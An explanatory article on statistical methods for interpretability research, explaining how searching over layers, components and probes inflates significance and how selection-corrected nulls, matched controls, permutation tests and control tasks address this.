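# Null models that account for search in interpretability research

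## Why the best of many candidates cannot be tested as if it were the only one

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies which properties a trained neural network's internal signals track and which of its parts produce a given behaviour. Much of this work involves searching in many places. A language model passes every text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A researcher can examine any layer and any direction through those numbers, using any way of scoring a match, and will usually report the place where the match was best. A null model describes the scores that the same procedure would give if the structure in question were absent. In interpretability, the null model has to account for the search as well as the final measurement, which ordinary significance tests don't do.

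### A direction for sentiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model tracks sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. She runs 300 film reviews, half positive and half negative, through the model and stores the activations at one layer and one position, say the last word, which gives her one vector per review. This set of vectors is the *representation*, and the *target* is the property she hopes to find in it, here the label "positive" or "negative".

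She splits the representation into parts because a vector with thousands of entries can't be compared directly with a yes-or-no label. A way of splitting it is called a *decomposition*. Single neurons are one decomposition, and principal components are another. The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors spread out most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread, and so on. She takes the first component and correlates the reviews' positions along it with their labels. This correlation is her *functional*, the rule that turns a representation and a target into one number. The accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations, would be a different functional.

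Say the correlation is 0.12. To judge it, she needs the *null distribution*, the spread of scores the procedure gives when the claimed structure is absent. The *p-value* is the share of that distribution at least as extreme as her score. The American Statistical Association's definition, given in the *ASA Statement on Statistical Significance and P-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), is likewise a probability under a specified statistical model. With 300 reviews, a correlation beyond about 0.113 in either direction has a p-value under 0.05, the usual threshold, so 0.12 passes.

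This reasoning is sound if she chose the layer, the component and the functional before seeing any scores, but researchers often choose them afterwards. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to find a sentiment direction in each layer of a model, and one of their main tables gives each method's best result across layers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sweep over all 32 layers to find the best one for a probe, but the choice uses only training data and so cannot bias results on the evaluation sets.

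### What selection does to a p-value

A *candidate* is any combination of layer, part, functional, target and settings that the researcher could have reported, and the *search family* is the set of all candidates. The p-value for a candidate fixed in advance is the probability that this candidate would score at least as high by chance. When the candidate is chosen because it scored highest, the relevant probability is that at least one candidate in the family would score that high by chance, which can be much larger.

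The calculation is short when the tests are independent. Let α be the threshold, and suppose that no candidate carries any real signal.

- Each test passes by chance with probability α, and so fails with probability 1 − α.
- All K tests fail with probability (1 − α)^K.
- At least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K.

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive across a set of tests. A model with 28 blocks has 29 layers if we count the input embeddings. If we test one candidate per layer at α = 0.05 and the tests are independent, the family-wise error rate is 1 − 0.95^29, or about 77%. A researcher who reports her best layer would therefore find a "significant" sentiment direction about three times in four in a model that has none.

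The same formula gives the typical p-value of the winner. With any value x in place of α, 1 − (1 − x)^29 is the probability that the smallest of the 29 p-values falls below x. This probability reaches one half at x ≈ 0.024, so half of all such searches through pure noise end with a best layer at p = 0.024 or lower. For the winner to pass by chance only 5% of the time, the threshold for each layer has to drop to about 0.0018.

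Real layers are not independent, so the error rate is lower than 77%. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) read their models at the residual stream, the running total of the input embedding and everything the blocks have added so far. Neighbouring layers therefore share most of their contents. If all 29 layers were exact copies, the search would amount to a single test and the error rate would be 5%. The rate for an actual model lies between 5% and 77%, depending on the model and the data. Different methods can also find nearly the same direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 99.1% between the directions from logistic regression and from a plain difference of class averages, so trying both is hardly more of a search than trying one.

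Correlation between layers also makes false positives cluster. The expected number is 29 × 0.05 = 1.45 whether or not the layers are correlated, so if most searches now turn up none, the rest must turn up several, and these will tend to be in adjacent layers. When correlated layers in a band all pass, they may therefore be one chance result counted several times, even though the band looks more convincing than a single isolated layer.

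Fitting a direction to the labels adds another search within each layer. When the activations have more dimensions than there are reviews, some direction will usually separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore score the fitted direction on reviews not used in the fit. But if they then choose the layer with the best held-out score, they reintroduce selection, this time among layers.

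Selection also inflates the winning score, a separate problem from false positives. A candidate wins partly on merit and partly because noise favoured it, and a score computed on the same data includes that noise. How much this matters depends on how strong the signal is. Sadeghi and Becker chose their layer in advance, at about 0.44 of the model's depth, and afterwards checked it against a sweep of ten depths. For sentiment, the area under the ROC curve (the probability that a random positive review outscores a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance) was between 0.964 and 0.980 at the chosen layer in three models. In the sweep, they first picked the best direction in each layer on the same data they used for the reported scores. They then picked it on one half of the held-out data and scored it on the other, and the results did not change substantially. Luck across ten depths could not plausibly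 explain scores this far above 0.5 on 1,000 held-out reviews, though it could easily explain a correlation of 0.12.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

Brain imaging researchers ran into this problem earlier and on a larger scale. Functional MRI divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the standard analysis tests each voxel separately. At the Human Brain Mapping conference in June 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues presented a scan of a dead salmon in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009). They had shown the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009) brought the presentation to readers outside neuroscience.

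Bennett and colleagues then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. They used a threshold of p < 0.001, much stricter than 0.05, and required active voxels to come in clusters of at least three. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and several of these formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity. Before the cluster rule, chance alone would produce about eight voxels on average at that threshold. They repeated the test with standard corrections for the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. No voxel survived either correction, even when they relaxed the permitted rate to 0.25.

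Bennett, Baird and colleagues later published the study as a journal article with the same main title, in which they argued against the defence that a strict threshold plus a minimum cluster size is enough protection. They objected that researchers used the same cutoffs for searches of 15,000 and 45,000 voxels, though one cutoff cannot be right for both. Any fixed threshold, however strict, fails once the search is large enough. In the five journals they examined, the share of 2008 imaging papers that corrected for multiple comparisons ranged from 60% to about 75%.

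*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a language model. In place of the fish, it uses BERT, a widely studied text model, with random weights. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged each sentence's activations over its words. They then split the averages at every layer into principal components and correlated each component with the sentiment label. The paper's first figure shows the results as a grid with one cell for each pair of layer and component, coloured where p < 0.05. Some cells are coloured even though the network was never trained.

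They deliberately applied no correction, and they expect that a standard one would remove these weak correlations. In a grid of 12 layers by 10 components, for example, about six of the 120 cells would be coloured by chance, since a correlation need only exceed 0.113. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which would raise the required correlation to about 0.20.

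### Chance, and what was already in the input

No information about the photographs reached the salmon's brain, so everything in that scan was noise, but the random BERT did receive the reviews. Its weights are arbitrary but fixed, so a given word always enters the network as the same arbitrary vector, and the average over a review depends on which words it contained. Because negative reviews contain "awful" more often than positive ones do, some information about sentiment can pass through a network that has learned nothing, and a classifier can pick it up. In the second panel of the same figure, for example, a simple probe on the random network reaches better than trivial accuracy under cross-validation.

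So a high score may mislead in two ways, and a researcher has to ask about each.

1. Does the winning score exceed what the search would yield by chance?
2. Does the score reflect something the network learned, or something that was already in its input?

More data only helps rule out chance. With 30,000 reviews instead of 300, chance correlations shrink about tenfold, but a correlation that comes from the words themselves stays the same size and its p-value becomes tiny. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction between estimation error, which includes missing corrections, and a mismatch between what someone measured and what they claim. It treats the figure as a mixture of both.

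Inputs can also differ in more than the target property. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that positive and negative texts often differ in topic, wording and audience as well as in sentiment. A direction that separates them may therefore reflect topic rather than sentiment.

To answer the first question, the researcher needs a *selection-corrected null*, which is the null distribution of the winning score. If the K candidates have scores T₁, …, T_K and the winning score is t, the ordinary p-value is the probability, under the null, that one particular T is at least t. The corrected p-value is the probability that the largest T is at least t. The formula above gives the corrected p-value when the tests are independent. When they are correlated, researchers can estimate it by repeating the search on randomised data and recording the top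 score each time.

Answering the second question requires a *matched control*, an object that goes through the same procedure as the finding and matches it in everything that could raise the score except the claimed structure. If the claim is that training produced a sentiment direction, one possible control is a copy of the network with fresh random weights, which has the same architecture and is given the same reviews.

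A control can easily be only partly matched to the method it is compared with. Tigges and colleagues swapped the activation along their sentiment directions between positive and negative prompts and measured how often the model's predicted sentiment flipped. On a standard set of film reviews, the one-dimensional directions flipped between 12.3% and 53.5% of predictions, against 0.6% for a random direction. This is good evidence that these directions do something an arbitrary one doesn't. But the method that reached 53.5% trains its direction specifically to change the output, while the random direction had no training. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the training procedure and how much from a direction the model itself uses for sentiment.

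### Registering the candidates in advance

A *registered target* is one that a researcher writes down before she looks at the data. If she registers a single target, along with a single layer, component and functional, there is no selection and the ordinary p-value is correct. But if she registers 29 candidates and tests each at 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is still 77% for independent tests, because the derivation does not depend on when she wrote the list.

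Drug regulators apply this principle to clinical trials. A trial usually measures several outcomes, or endpoints, which its protocol names before the first patient enrols. The US Food and Drug Administration still devoted a guidance document, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), to the problem they pose. *FDA finalizes multiple endpoints guidance* (Eglovitch, 2022) quotes the agency's warning that false conclusions become a concern as endpoints multiply unless there is "appropriate adjustment for multiplicity".

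Registration does provide a known K. Without it, the family can grow as the researcher works. She might see a weak result for sentiment, try "enthusiasm" instead, and forget the first attempt. Wasserstein and Lazar call on researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, and warn that the problem arises even without formal multiple tests, whenever someone chooses what to present based on the results. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, compared ways of reading a probe score from a text and corrected for all 18 comparisons they had run, including six that involved a variant they then left out of the results table.

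## Listing what was searched and estimating what chance alone would produce

A corrected p-value depends on the number of candidates, and usually only the researcher who ran the search knows that number. Her first step is to write down the search family, before computing any scores if possible, and otherwise during the search.

### What belongs in the record

The record lists every choice that could have gone differently, with the options she allowed for each. For an invented search through one language model, using 200 sentences, it might look like this:

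| Choice | Options in the search |
|---|---|
| Model | 1, at one saved checkpoint |
| Layers | 8, every fourth layer of 32 |
| Token position | The last token of each sentence |
| Decomposition | The first 50 principal components at each layer |
| Functional | Absolute correlation between component and target |
| Targets | 5: sentiment, tense, formality, negation, sentence length |
| Preprocessing | Subtract the mean, nothing else |
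| Threshold | Corrected p below 0.05 |
| Random seeds | 1, for drawing the sentences |
| Tried and dropped | Nothing |

The family has 8 × 50 × 5 = 2,000 candidates. The last row is the easiest to leave out, but it counts because a candidate she scored and discarded had the same chance of winning as one she kept. Options she would have tried if the first had failed also count. She should also note whether she added sentences after an inconclusive result, because each time she tests the growing dataset, a random fluctuation could pass.

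Sion (2026) registered a search in this way in *Before the Choice*. Sion gave a language model a small graph and asked it to pick one of two routes, then used a probe on the activations just before the answer to try to identify a state on the route the model did *not* pick. The probe chose among six possible states, and a trial counted as a success only if the probe was right in two versions of the same graph.

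The protocol specified 17 positions in the stack of layers, 2 ranks (the rank limits how complex the probe can be), 4 strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and 3 random seeds, giving 17 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 408 main fits. Sion averaged over the seeds before choosing a winner, so the 408 fits amount to 136 candidates. The protocol also specified the score for choosing the winner and the order for breaking ties, and it ruled out choosing from an incomplete grid. Including the control probes, the programme totalled 2,150 fits.

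Sion also reports what it discarded, which shows readers how widely it searched before finding nothing. The first target was the final state of the unchosen route, but in all 300 pilot graphs it coincided with the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have found it by reading a number. Sion replaced this target before recording any activations. Three models failed a test of whether they could do the task at all, and a fourth, Gemma-4-31B, passed. The best setting scored 0.030 on the development data, where independent guessing would score 1/36, or about 0.028. On a sealed test set it scored 0.020, while a simple classifier given features of the text and the model's choice scored 0.195.

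Deciding which searches belong in a search family is partly a matter of judgement. Particle physicists face the same problem when they scan a range of masses for a new particle, and they call it the *look-elsewhere effect*. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a graduate student who might count only the range of her own scan, while the director of the laboratory could count every analysis done there. The same fluctuation may therefore look notable to the student and unremarkable to the director. By convention physicists use the analyst's own range, and Grosso and colleagues ask them to state it whenever they report a corrected p-value.

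Grosso and colleagues also discuss whether to count places where earlier work found nothing. Before the discovery of the Higgs boson, previous experiments had excluded masses below 114.4 GeV with 95% confidence. They favour counting that region because most physicists would still have claimed a discovery if a strong signal had turned up there. An interpretability researcher who is inclined to leave a layer or target off the list can likewise ask whether she would have reported a striking result there.

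Physics usually requires 5σ (five standard deviations, or a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷) to claim a discovery, which gives some protection against uncorrected searches. Grosso and colleagues trace this convention to a 1968 survey by Rosenfeld, who estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, enough to produce several 4σ flukes. A threshold of 0.05 lacks that margin, so interpretability researchers who use it need to keep a more careful count of what they searched.

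### Analyses that an agent runs

Analyses are harder to count when software does the searching. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, notes that automated and agentic systems can make it easy to run many more analyses, and more varied ones. An agent that writes its own code may try several layers, prompts and normalisations before it returns one result, and the failed attempts are lost unless the system stores them.

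*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system of language-model agents that keeps a log. It works mainly with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Given a request for features related to Spanish, for example, one agent tests every feature against each group of prompts and controls the false discovery rate across features. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4.0% of them.

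The correction covers the features within one run, but not the other prompt sets, layers or settings a user might try before settling on that run. InterpAgent logs its prompts, metrics and interventions, so someone can at least count those attempts afterwards.

A second agent starts from one description of what activates a feature and refines it over up to four rounds. The system then ranks all the descriptions on seven metrics. A refined description came first for about 64% of features when GPT-4o mini did the refining, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. If one original and four refined descriptions were equally good and the ranking were random, a refined one would come first 80% of the time, so these results are weaker evidence of improvement than they would be if the chance rate were 50%.

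The true chance rate is probably lower than 80%, because refined descriptions of one feature resemble each other and some runs may stop early. If the refined versions were all identical, they would count as a single competitor and the rate would be 50%. The win rates alone therefore don't establish that refinement helps. Individual cases are more direct evidence, though a case chosen for display has also been selected through a search. In one case, the original description mentioned technology and troubleshooting but missed that the feature responds to informal French, which the refined versions included.

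### How high the best chance score will be

Once the researcher knows K, she can estimate the best score that chance alone would produce. Suppose that when no structure is present, the K candidates have independent scores that each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The average number of scores above a level x is K times the probability that a single score exceeds x. The largest score tends to lie near the level where this average is about one.

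For large x the probability of exceeding x is roughly e^(−x²/2) / (x√(2π)). If we keep only the exponential, the condition becomes K e^(−x²/2) = 1, which gives

x ≈ √(2 ln K).

This is too high, because the factor we dropped makes large scores rarer. If we put it back and solve again, x falls by (ln ln K + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln K)). The distribution of the maximum also has a long upper tail, which pulls its mean up by about 0.577/√(2 ln K). Together these corrections give

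mean of the largest score ≈ √(2 ln K) − (ln ln K + 1.38) / (2√(2 ln K)).

The difference between the two formulas is large for realistic numbers of candidates. In Biau's example with 2,981 candidates, the first formula gives 4.00 standard errors and the corrected formula gives 3.57, while the exact mean is 3.54.

### A correlation of 0.29 among 2,000 candidates

Suppose the best correlation found in the table's search is |r| = 0.29, between one component and sentiment. If this had been the only candidate tested, the p-value with 200 sentences would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

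The earlier formula for independent tests implies that half of all searches through 2,000 pure-noise candidates would produce a best p-value of about 0.00035 or lower. With 200 sentences, that corresponds to a best |r| of about 0.25 or more.

The corrected formula gives nearly the same answer. Since she looks at the absolute correlation, a candidate can rank first by being strongly positive or strongly negative, so we use 4,000 in place of 2,000. The formula gives 3.64 standard errors. When there is no relationship, the standard error of a correlation is 1/√(n − 1), here about 0.071, so the best |r| should be about 0.26. The uncorrected √(2 ln 4,000) would give 0.29, which would make her result look typical of the best correlation found by chance.

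Her correlation is somewhat stronger than chance alone would usually produce in a search of this size. Its Bonferroni-corrected p-value is 2,000 × 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about 0.06, just above the 0.05 threshold, which would have required |r| of about 0.293.

Whether the result looks significant depends heavily on the record of what she searched, even when the sentences, the model and the winning correlation stay the same. If she had considered only sentiment from the start, there would have been 400 candidates and the corrected p-value would be about 0.013. If she had tried ten token positions and written down only the best, there would have been 20,000 candidates. The best correlation from chance alone would then typically be 0.29, the same as the one she found, and the corrected p-value for independent tests would be about 0.47.

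These figures also depend on the far tail of the null distribution, at p-values around 10⁻⁵. The standard formula for a correlation's p-value can be badly wrong there if the activations are very uneven, for example when a feature is active on only a few sentences.

The same reasoning applies to Sion's grid of 136 settings. If each setting had a 1/36 chance of succeeding on each of the 77 development pairs, independently for each seed, the best average over three seeds would typically be about 0.06. Overlap between the settings would lower this figure, and Sion warns that 1/36 is only a rough reference point. Still, the winning setting's score of 0.030 gives no hint of a signal.

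### Directions fitted to the data

Training a probe on labelled activations searches a continuum of directions for the one that best matches the target, and the researcher sees only that direction. The candidates cannot be counted, so the number of dimensions determines how well a probe could match the target by chance.

Suppose a linear regression has n examples and d predictors unrelated to the target. Once we subtract its mean, the target is a vector in an (n − 1)-dimensional space. If it is pure noise, it points in a random direction. The predictors span d of those dimensions, so on average they capture d/(n − 1) of the target's squared length. This share is R², the proportion of variance the regression explains on the data used to fit it.

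In the running example, suppose the researcher combines the 50 components of one layer in a regression instead of testing them one at a time as before. With 200 sentences, the expected R² from noise is 50/199, or 0.25, so the fitted combination correlates with the target at about 0.50. The best single component out of 50 would typically reach a correlation of only 0.17. With 199 non-redundant predictors, the regression would fit any target perfectly.

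Biau reaches the same scaling by treating every direction in a p-dimensional space as a candidate. The best direction then beats a fixed one by about √p standard errors, even though there are infinitely many to choose from. With p = 50 and a standard error of 0.071, this gives 0.50 again.

Classification has a similar limit. Thomas Cover showed in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition* (1965) how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can separate. The points must be in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments such as three on a line. For n points in d dimensions, the number of separable labellings is

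2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)],

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. Dividing by the 2^n possible labellings gives the probability that random labels are separable. It equals the probability of at most d heads in n − 1 coin tosses.

For 200 sentences with coin-flip labels, the probability of perfect training accuracy is below 1% in 80 dimensions, exactly 50% in 99, and above 99% in 120. It reaches 100% at 199 dimensions and stays there. The activations of a large language model have thousands of dimensions, so perfect accuracy on the 200 training sentences is no evidence that the model tracks the label.

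Fitting can produce apparent structure even without labels. *Projection pursuit* methods search for a direction or plane along which the data look interesting, for instance because they fall into clusters. Diaconis and Freedman's *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (1984) showed that, under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data look approximately like a bell curve. Two clean clusters are therefore less surprising in a projection found by search than in one chosen at random, because a search selects unusual projections, and those can look like almost anything.

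Suppose 200 sentences have activations in 4,096 dimensions. Finding a direction that places each sentence at a chosen position means solving 200 linear equations with 4,096 unknowns, which is always possible unless the activations are linearly dependent. A researcher can therefore find a direction that puts the sentences into two tight groups or seven evenly spaced ones, or two directions that arrange them in a circle. Plotting the first two principal components leaves her far less freedom, because those directions depend on the spread of the data and not on the shape she hopes to see.

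*Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) works out which shapes can appear in projections of pure Gaussian noise. When the number of dimensions grows much faster than the number of examples, every distribution can be approximated by some projection. When the two grow in proportion, only some non-Gaussian shapes are possible, and the ratio determines which. When the examples far outnumber the dimensions, every projection looks Gaussian. In the proportional case, restricting the search to projections that use only a few variables also removes the spurious structure. A researcher who reports a shape in a fitted plane should therefore record how many examples and dimensions went into the fit, and whether she restricted the directions searched.

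### When candidates overlap

The 2,000-candidate calculation treats the tests as independent, but neighbouring layers share most of their contents and the targets may be related. Researchers therefore often replace K with a smaller *effective number of tests*, the number of independent candidates that would give the same result.

Overlap between analyses can make a search considerably smaller in effect. Biau considers a researcher who makes p yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to normalise the activations, and keeps the best of the 2^p resulting analyses. In his model, every decision shifts the result up or down by an independent random amount of similar size, so the best analysis takes the favourable option each time. On average, it beats a fixed analysis by √(2p/π) standard errors. With ten decisions, the best of the 1,024 analyses has an average advantage of 2.5 standard errors, about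 the same as the best of a hundred independent analyses. The best of 1,024 independent analyses would have an average advantage of about 3.2.

However, the effective number of candidates depends on what we want to calculate. Suppose 2,000 scores all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Each consists of a part they all share and a part of its own. Only the individual parts affect which score wins, so Biau's formula multiplies the average winning score by √(1 − 0.5), which lowers it from 3.4 to 2.4 standard errors. About 80 independent candidates would give the same average. But the shared part still moves every score up or down together, which makes the winning score more variable. The level it exceeds only 5% of the time is about the same as for 400 independent candidates, so a threshold based on 80 would be too low.

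Particle physics searches also show that overlapping tests can require a smaller correction than their number suggests. Physicists call the p-value at the mass with the strongest signal *local* and the p-value corrected for searching many masses *global*. The global p-value divided by the local one is the *trial factor*. Grosso and colleagues simulated searches for a narrow bump in data that contained only a smooth background. They scanned 350 masses, but the trial factor was only about 50 at a local significance of about 3.2σ, because the assumed bump was much wider than the gap between neighbouring masses and adjacent tests therefore used almost the same data. Cutting the scan to 100 masses lowered the factor only to about 48.

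The trial factor depends more on the width of the bump than on the number of masses tested. In their simulations, the trial factor for a narrow bump is close to the scan range divided by the bump's width, but only around 3σ. Their formula gives about 48 at 3σ and 76 at 5σ, so even in this case a single effective number of trials isn't enough. In the actual Higgs search, ATLAS reported 5.9σ locally and 5.1σ globally, a trial factor of about 100.

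Physicists rarely calculate such factors by direct simulation, because a global significance of 5σ corresponds to about three chances in ten million and would take around ten million simulated datasets to estimate. Gross and Vitells devised a shortcut based on earlier work by Davies. The test score traces a curve as the assumed mass changes, and each time the curve rises through a given level there is another chance of a false discovery. The curve rarely crosses high levels, so Gross and Vitells count crossings at a low level in about a hundred simulated datasets and extrapolate to the higher one. In the bump simulations, the curve crossed the low level about 4.6 times per dataset and the level of interest about 0.04 times.

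The extrapolation works because the rate at which crossings become rarer is known from theory. The theory assumes the score at each mass follows a chi-squared distribution (the distribution of a sum of squared normal variables) and changes smoothly from one mass to the next. Grosso and colleagues explain that a statistic from a trained machine-learning model generally doesn't meet this assumption. Training adapts the model to fluctuations anywhere in the data, and the tail of the resulting null distribution has no known form to extrapolate from. Physicists then have to sample the tail directly, retraining the model for every simulated dataset.

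The shortcut can still work when machine learning is involved. Grosso and colleagues cite a search that first used simulations to turn the learned scores into calibrated p-values, then applied Gross–Vitells to the scan over masses. Interpretability researchers face the same obstacle with probes, and a further one with layers, which are few and separate. When the scanned points are effectively independent, extrapolating from a low level overstates the trial factor by about a factor of two. But a researcher working at the 0.05 significance level doesn't need to estimate probabilities of one in ten million, so she needs far fewer direct simulations than a physicist does.

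### Choosing on one score and reporting another

Researchers often choose a candidate using one measure and report its result on another. For example, someone might choose the layer where a probe is most accurate, then report how strongly the model's output changes when she adds the probe's direction to the activations. The reported effect may still need correction, even though she never searched for a large one.

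Biau proves how much of the selection carries over. In the model, K independent candidates all have the same true effect, and each has a selection score and a reported score. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in the two. If M is the largest of the K selection scores in standard units, the reported effect equals

true effect + standard error × (ρM + √(1 − ρ²) E),

where E is ordinary noise with mean zero. The upward bias is ρ times what it would have been if she had selected on the reported score directly. With 2,981 candidates, where the average of M is 3.54, a correlation of 0.5 inflates the result by about 1.8 standard errors, and a correlation of 0.1 by about 0.35.

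ρ describes correlation in the noise, not in the true strengths. Two scores computed on the same sentences can share noise because an odd sentence affects both. Measuring them on separate sentences removes this source of correlation and the resulting bias. Sion's rejection of three models can be read the same way. Sion rejected them based on their task performance, before anybody had fitted a probe, so the rejection could inflate the probe's score only to the extent that the task and probe scores shared noise.

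The spread of results across repeated studies does little to reveal the inflation. When ρ is well below 1, most of the variation in the reported effect comes from E, and it looks much like the variation of an analysis fixed in advance. When the researcher selects directly on the reported score, the results can even look more reliable than usual. In Biau's example with 2,981 independent candidates, the standard deviation across repeated studies falls from 0.100 for a fixed candidate to about 0.033 for the winner. Two studies would report nearly the same inflated number but would pick the same candidate only once in 2,981 times.

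Averaging several such studies doesn't remove the upward shift, because each study contains it. The pattern depends on always selecting in one direction. If the researcher takes the largest effect regardless of sign and the true effect is zero, two studies agree on the sign only half the time. Biau therefore recommends recording the analysis selected in each study, and preferably every analysis considered. If a new search on new sentences finds an effect of the same size in an unrelated layer, the agreement may come from the search procedure and is weak evidence for either layer.

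## Choosing the control: what to randomise and what to keep

The formulas so far assume that, by chance alone, every candidate's score follows a known bell curve. Scores from real activations often don't, so researchers usually build the null distribution by experiment. They randomise one part of the setup, run the same procedure again, and repeat this many times. The explanations that a high score rules out depend on which part they randomised and which parts they kept.

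Suppose a researcher makes B randomised versions and b of them score at least as high as the real one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the standard estimate

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

Adding 1 to both counts treats the real result as one more draw from the null distribution, which it would be if the null hypothesis were true. The false positive rate then stays at or below the threshold for any B, but B limits how small p can get. With 100 randomised versions, p can't fall below 1/101, or about 0.0099. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran into this limit in *SteerCheck* when they compared one result with three kinds of control at a threshold of 0.01. After a correction for three comparisons, the smallest p-value possible with 100 draws was 3/101, or about 0.03, so they used 320.

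The main ways to randomise are these:

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What a high score then rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, shuffled freely | Activations, number of each label | A chance match between activations and labels |
| Labels, shuffled within pairs or groups | Also which items belong together | A chance match among items on the same topic |
| One random label per distinct word | Activations, and a consistent label for each word | A probe that only memorised words |
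| A direction, all directions equally likely | Length | An effect that almost any direction would have |
| A direction drawn with the activations' covariance | Also how much the activations vary along each direction | An effect of any direction typical of the activations |
| Labels, with the direction refitted to them | The whole fitting procedure | An effect of the fitting procedure alone |
| The activations themselves | Their means and covariances | A pattern that follows from those simpler statistics |
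| All the network's weights | Architecture and inputs | Structure available without training |
| The weights after the embeddings | Also the trained embeddings | Structure that survives from the embeddings through random layers |

Researchers also compare sparse-autoencoder features with random dictionaries, and circuits with random circuits.

### Permuted labels and exchangeability

A permutation test reshuffles the labels and leaves the activations alone. It is valid when the labels are *exchangeable* under the null hypothesis, meaning that every rearrangement the test uses gives a dataset exactly as probable as the original. If 200 unrelated sentences each got their label from a separate coin toss, and the activations are independent of the labels, every order of the labels is equally likely and the researcher can use any shuffle.

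Interpretability datasets often lack this property because researchers build them from pairs of examples. Suppose a researcher has 100 topics, with one true and one false statement about each, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy". She wants to know whether true and false statements differ in their average position along a direction she fixed in advance. The two statements about a topic share a topic effect, which has a standard deviation of 3 across topics, and each statement also has its own noise, with a standard deviation of 1. She finds that the true statements lie 0.4 further along the direction on average.

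A free shuffle will often label both statements about Paris "true", which her design never allows. In the real data, each topic contributes one statement to each side, so the topic effects cancel when she subtracts the averages. After a free shuffle they no longer cancel, so the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of √(10 × 2/100), or about 0.45, and her result of 0.4 gets a two-sided p-value of about 0.37. If she instead tosses a coin for each topic to decide whether to swap its two labels, the topic effects still cancel. The standard deviation is then about 0.15 and the p-value is about 0.007.

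In this example free shuffling hides a real effect, but it can also produce false ones when related items share a label. Suppose she has only 20 unrelated statements, ten true and ten false, and writes each in ten different ways. She again has 200 sentences, but a few unusual topics in either group can now produce a large difference. With the same spreads as before and no effect of truth, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 1.35, while free shuffling still puts it at about 0.45. Roughly half of such experiments would pass at 0.05. She should shuffle labels among the 20 statements and give all ten versions of a statement the same label.

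Pairs can also distort a probe's accuracy. If cross-validation puts the true statement about Paris in the training set and the false one in the test set, a probe that mainly detects topics will label the false one "true". If there is no truth signal, the probe's accuracy then falls below 50%. Shuffling labels freely hides this problem because about half the pairs get two matching labels, and in those pairs the topic predicts the correct label. Keeping both statements in the same fold avoids the problem.

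*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether language-model agents discriminate between groups of people, uses matched sets of six variants. It proves that permuting the group labels within each set gives the exact null distribution, with no assumption about the shape of the noise. It also shows that this test cannot work for one of its scores, which depends only on the highest and lowest values in each set. Reordering the set doesn't change those values, so every permutation returns the original score and p = 1 whether or not the agent discriminates. The benchmark's software blocks the test for that score.

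With more than two labels, the researcher may have to relabel a group of items together. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) trained probes to tell whether evidence favours a claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved or concerns the wrong target. For each scenario, the experimenters drew a random permutation of these four labels and applied it to every item in that scenario. Items that had shared a label still shared one, so the null kept the grouping and removed only the meaning of the labels.

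*Measured or Real?* (2026) measured how often a grouped permutation gives false positives when comparing models on benchmarks. Its null shuffles scores between models separately for each question, so that a hard question stays hard. Any difference between models in the shuffled data is therefore false. In 200 permutations of each of four benchmarks, the share with at least one false difference was between 5.0% and 7.0%, consistent with the intended 5% given sampling errors of 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points.

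### Random labels that a probe can memorise

Shuffled labels don't show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence. A probe might identify the word "walk" from its vector and label it a verb because it learned in training that "walk" is usually a verb. It could then score well without using any grammatical information in the vector.

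Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a *control task* by assigning each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and using that tag wherever the word appeared. If they had shuffled the tags freely, "walk" could have been a noun in one sentence and an adverb in the next, leaving the probe nothing to memorise. ELMo can't have learned the random assignment during training, but a probe can learn it by memorising words. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

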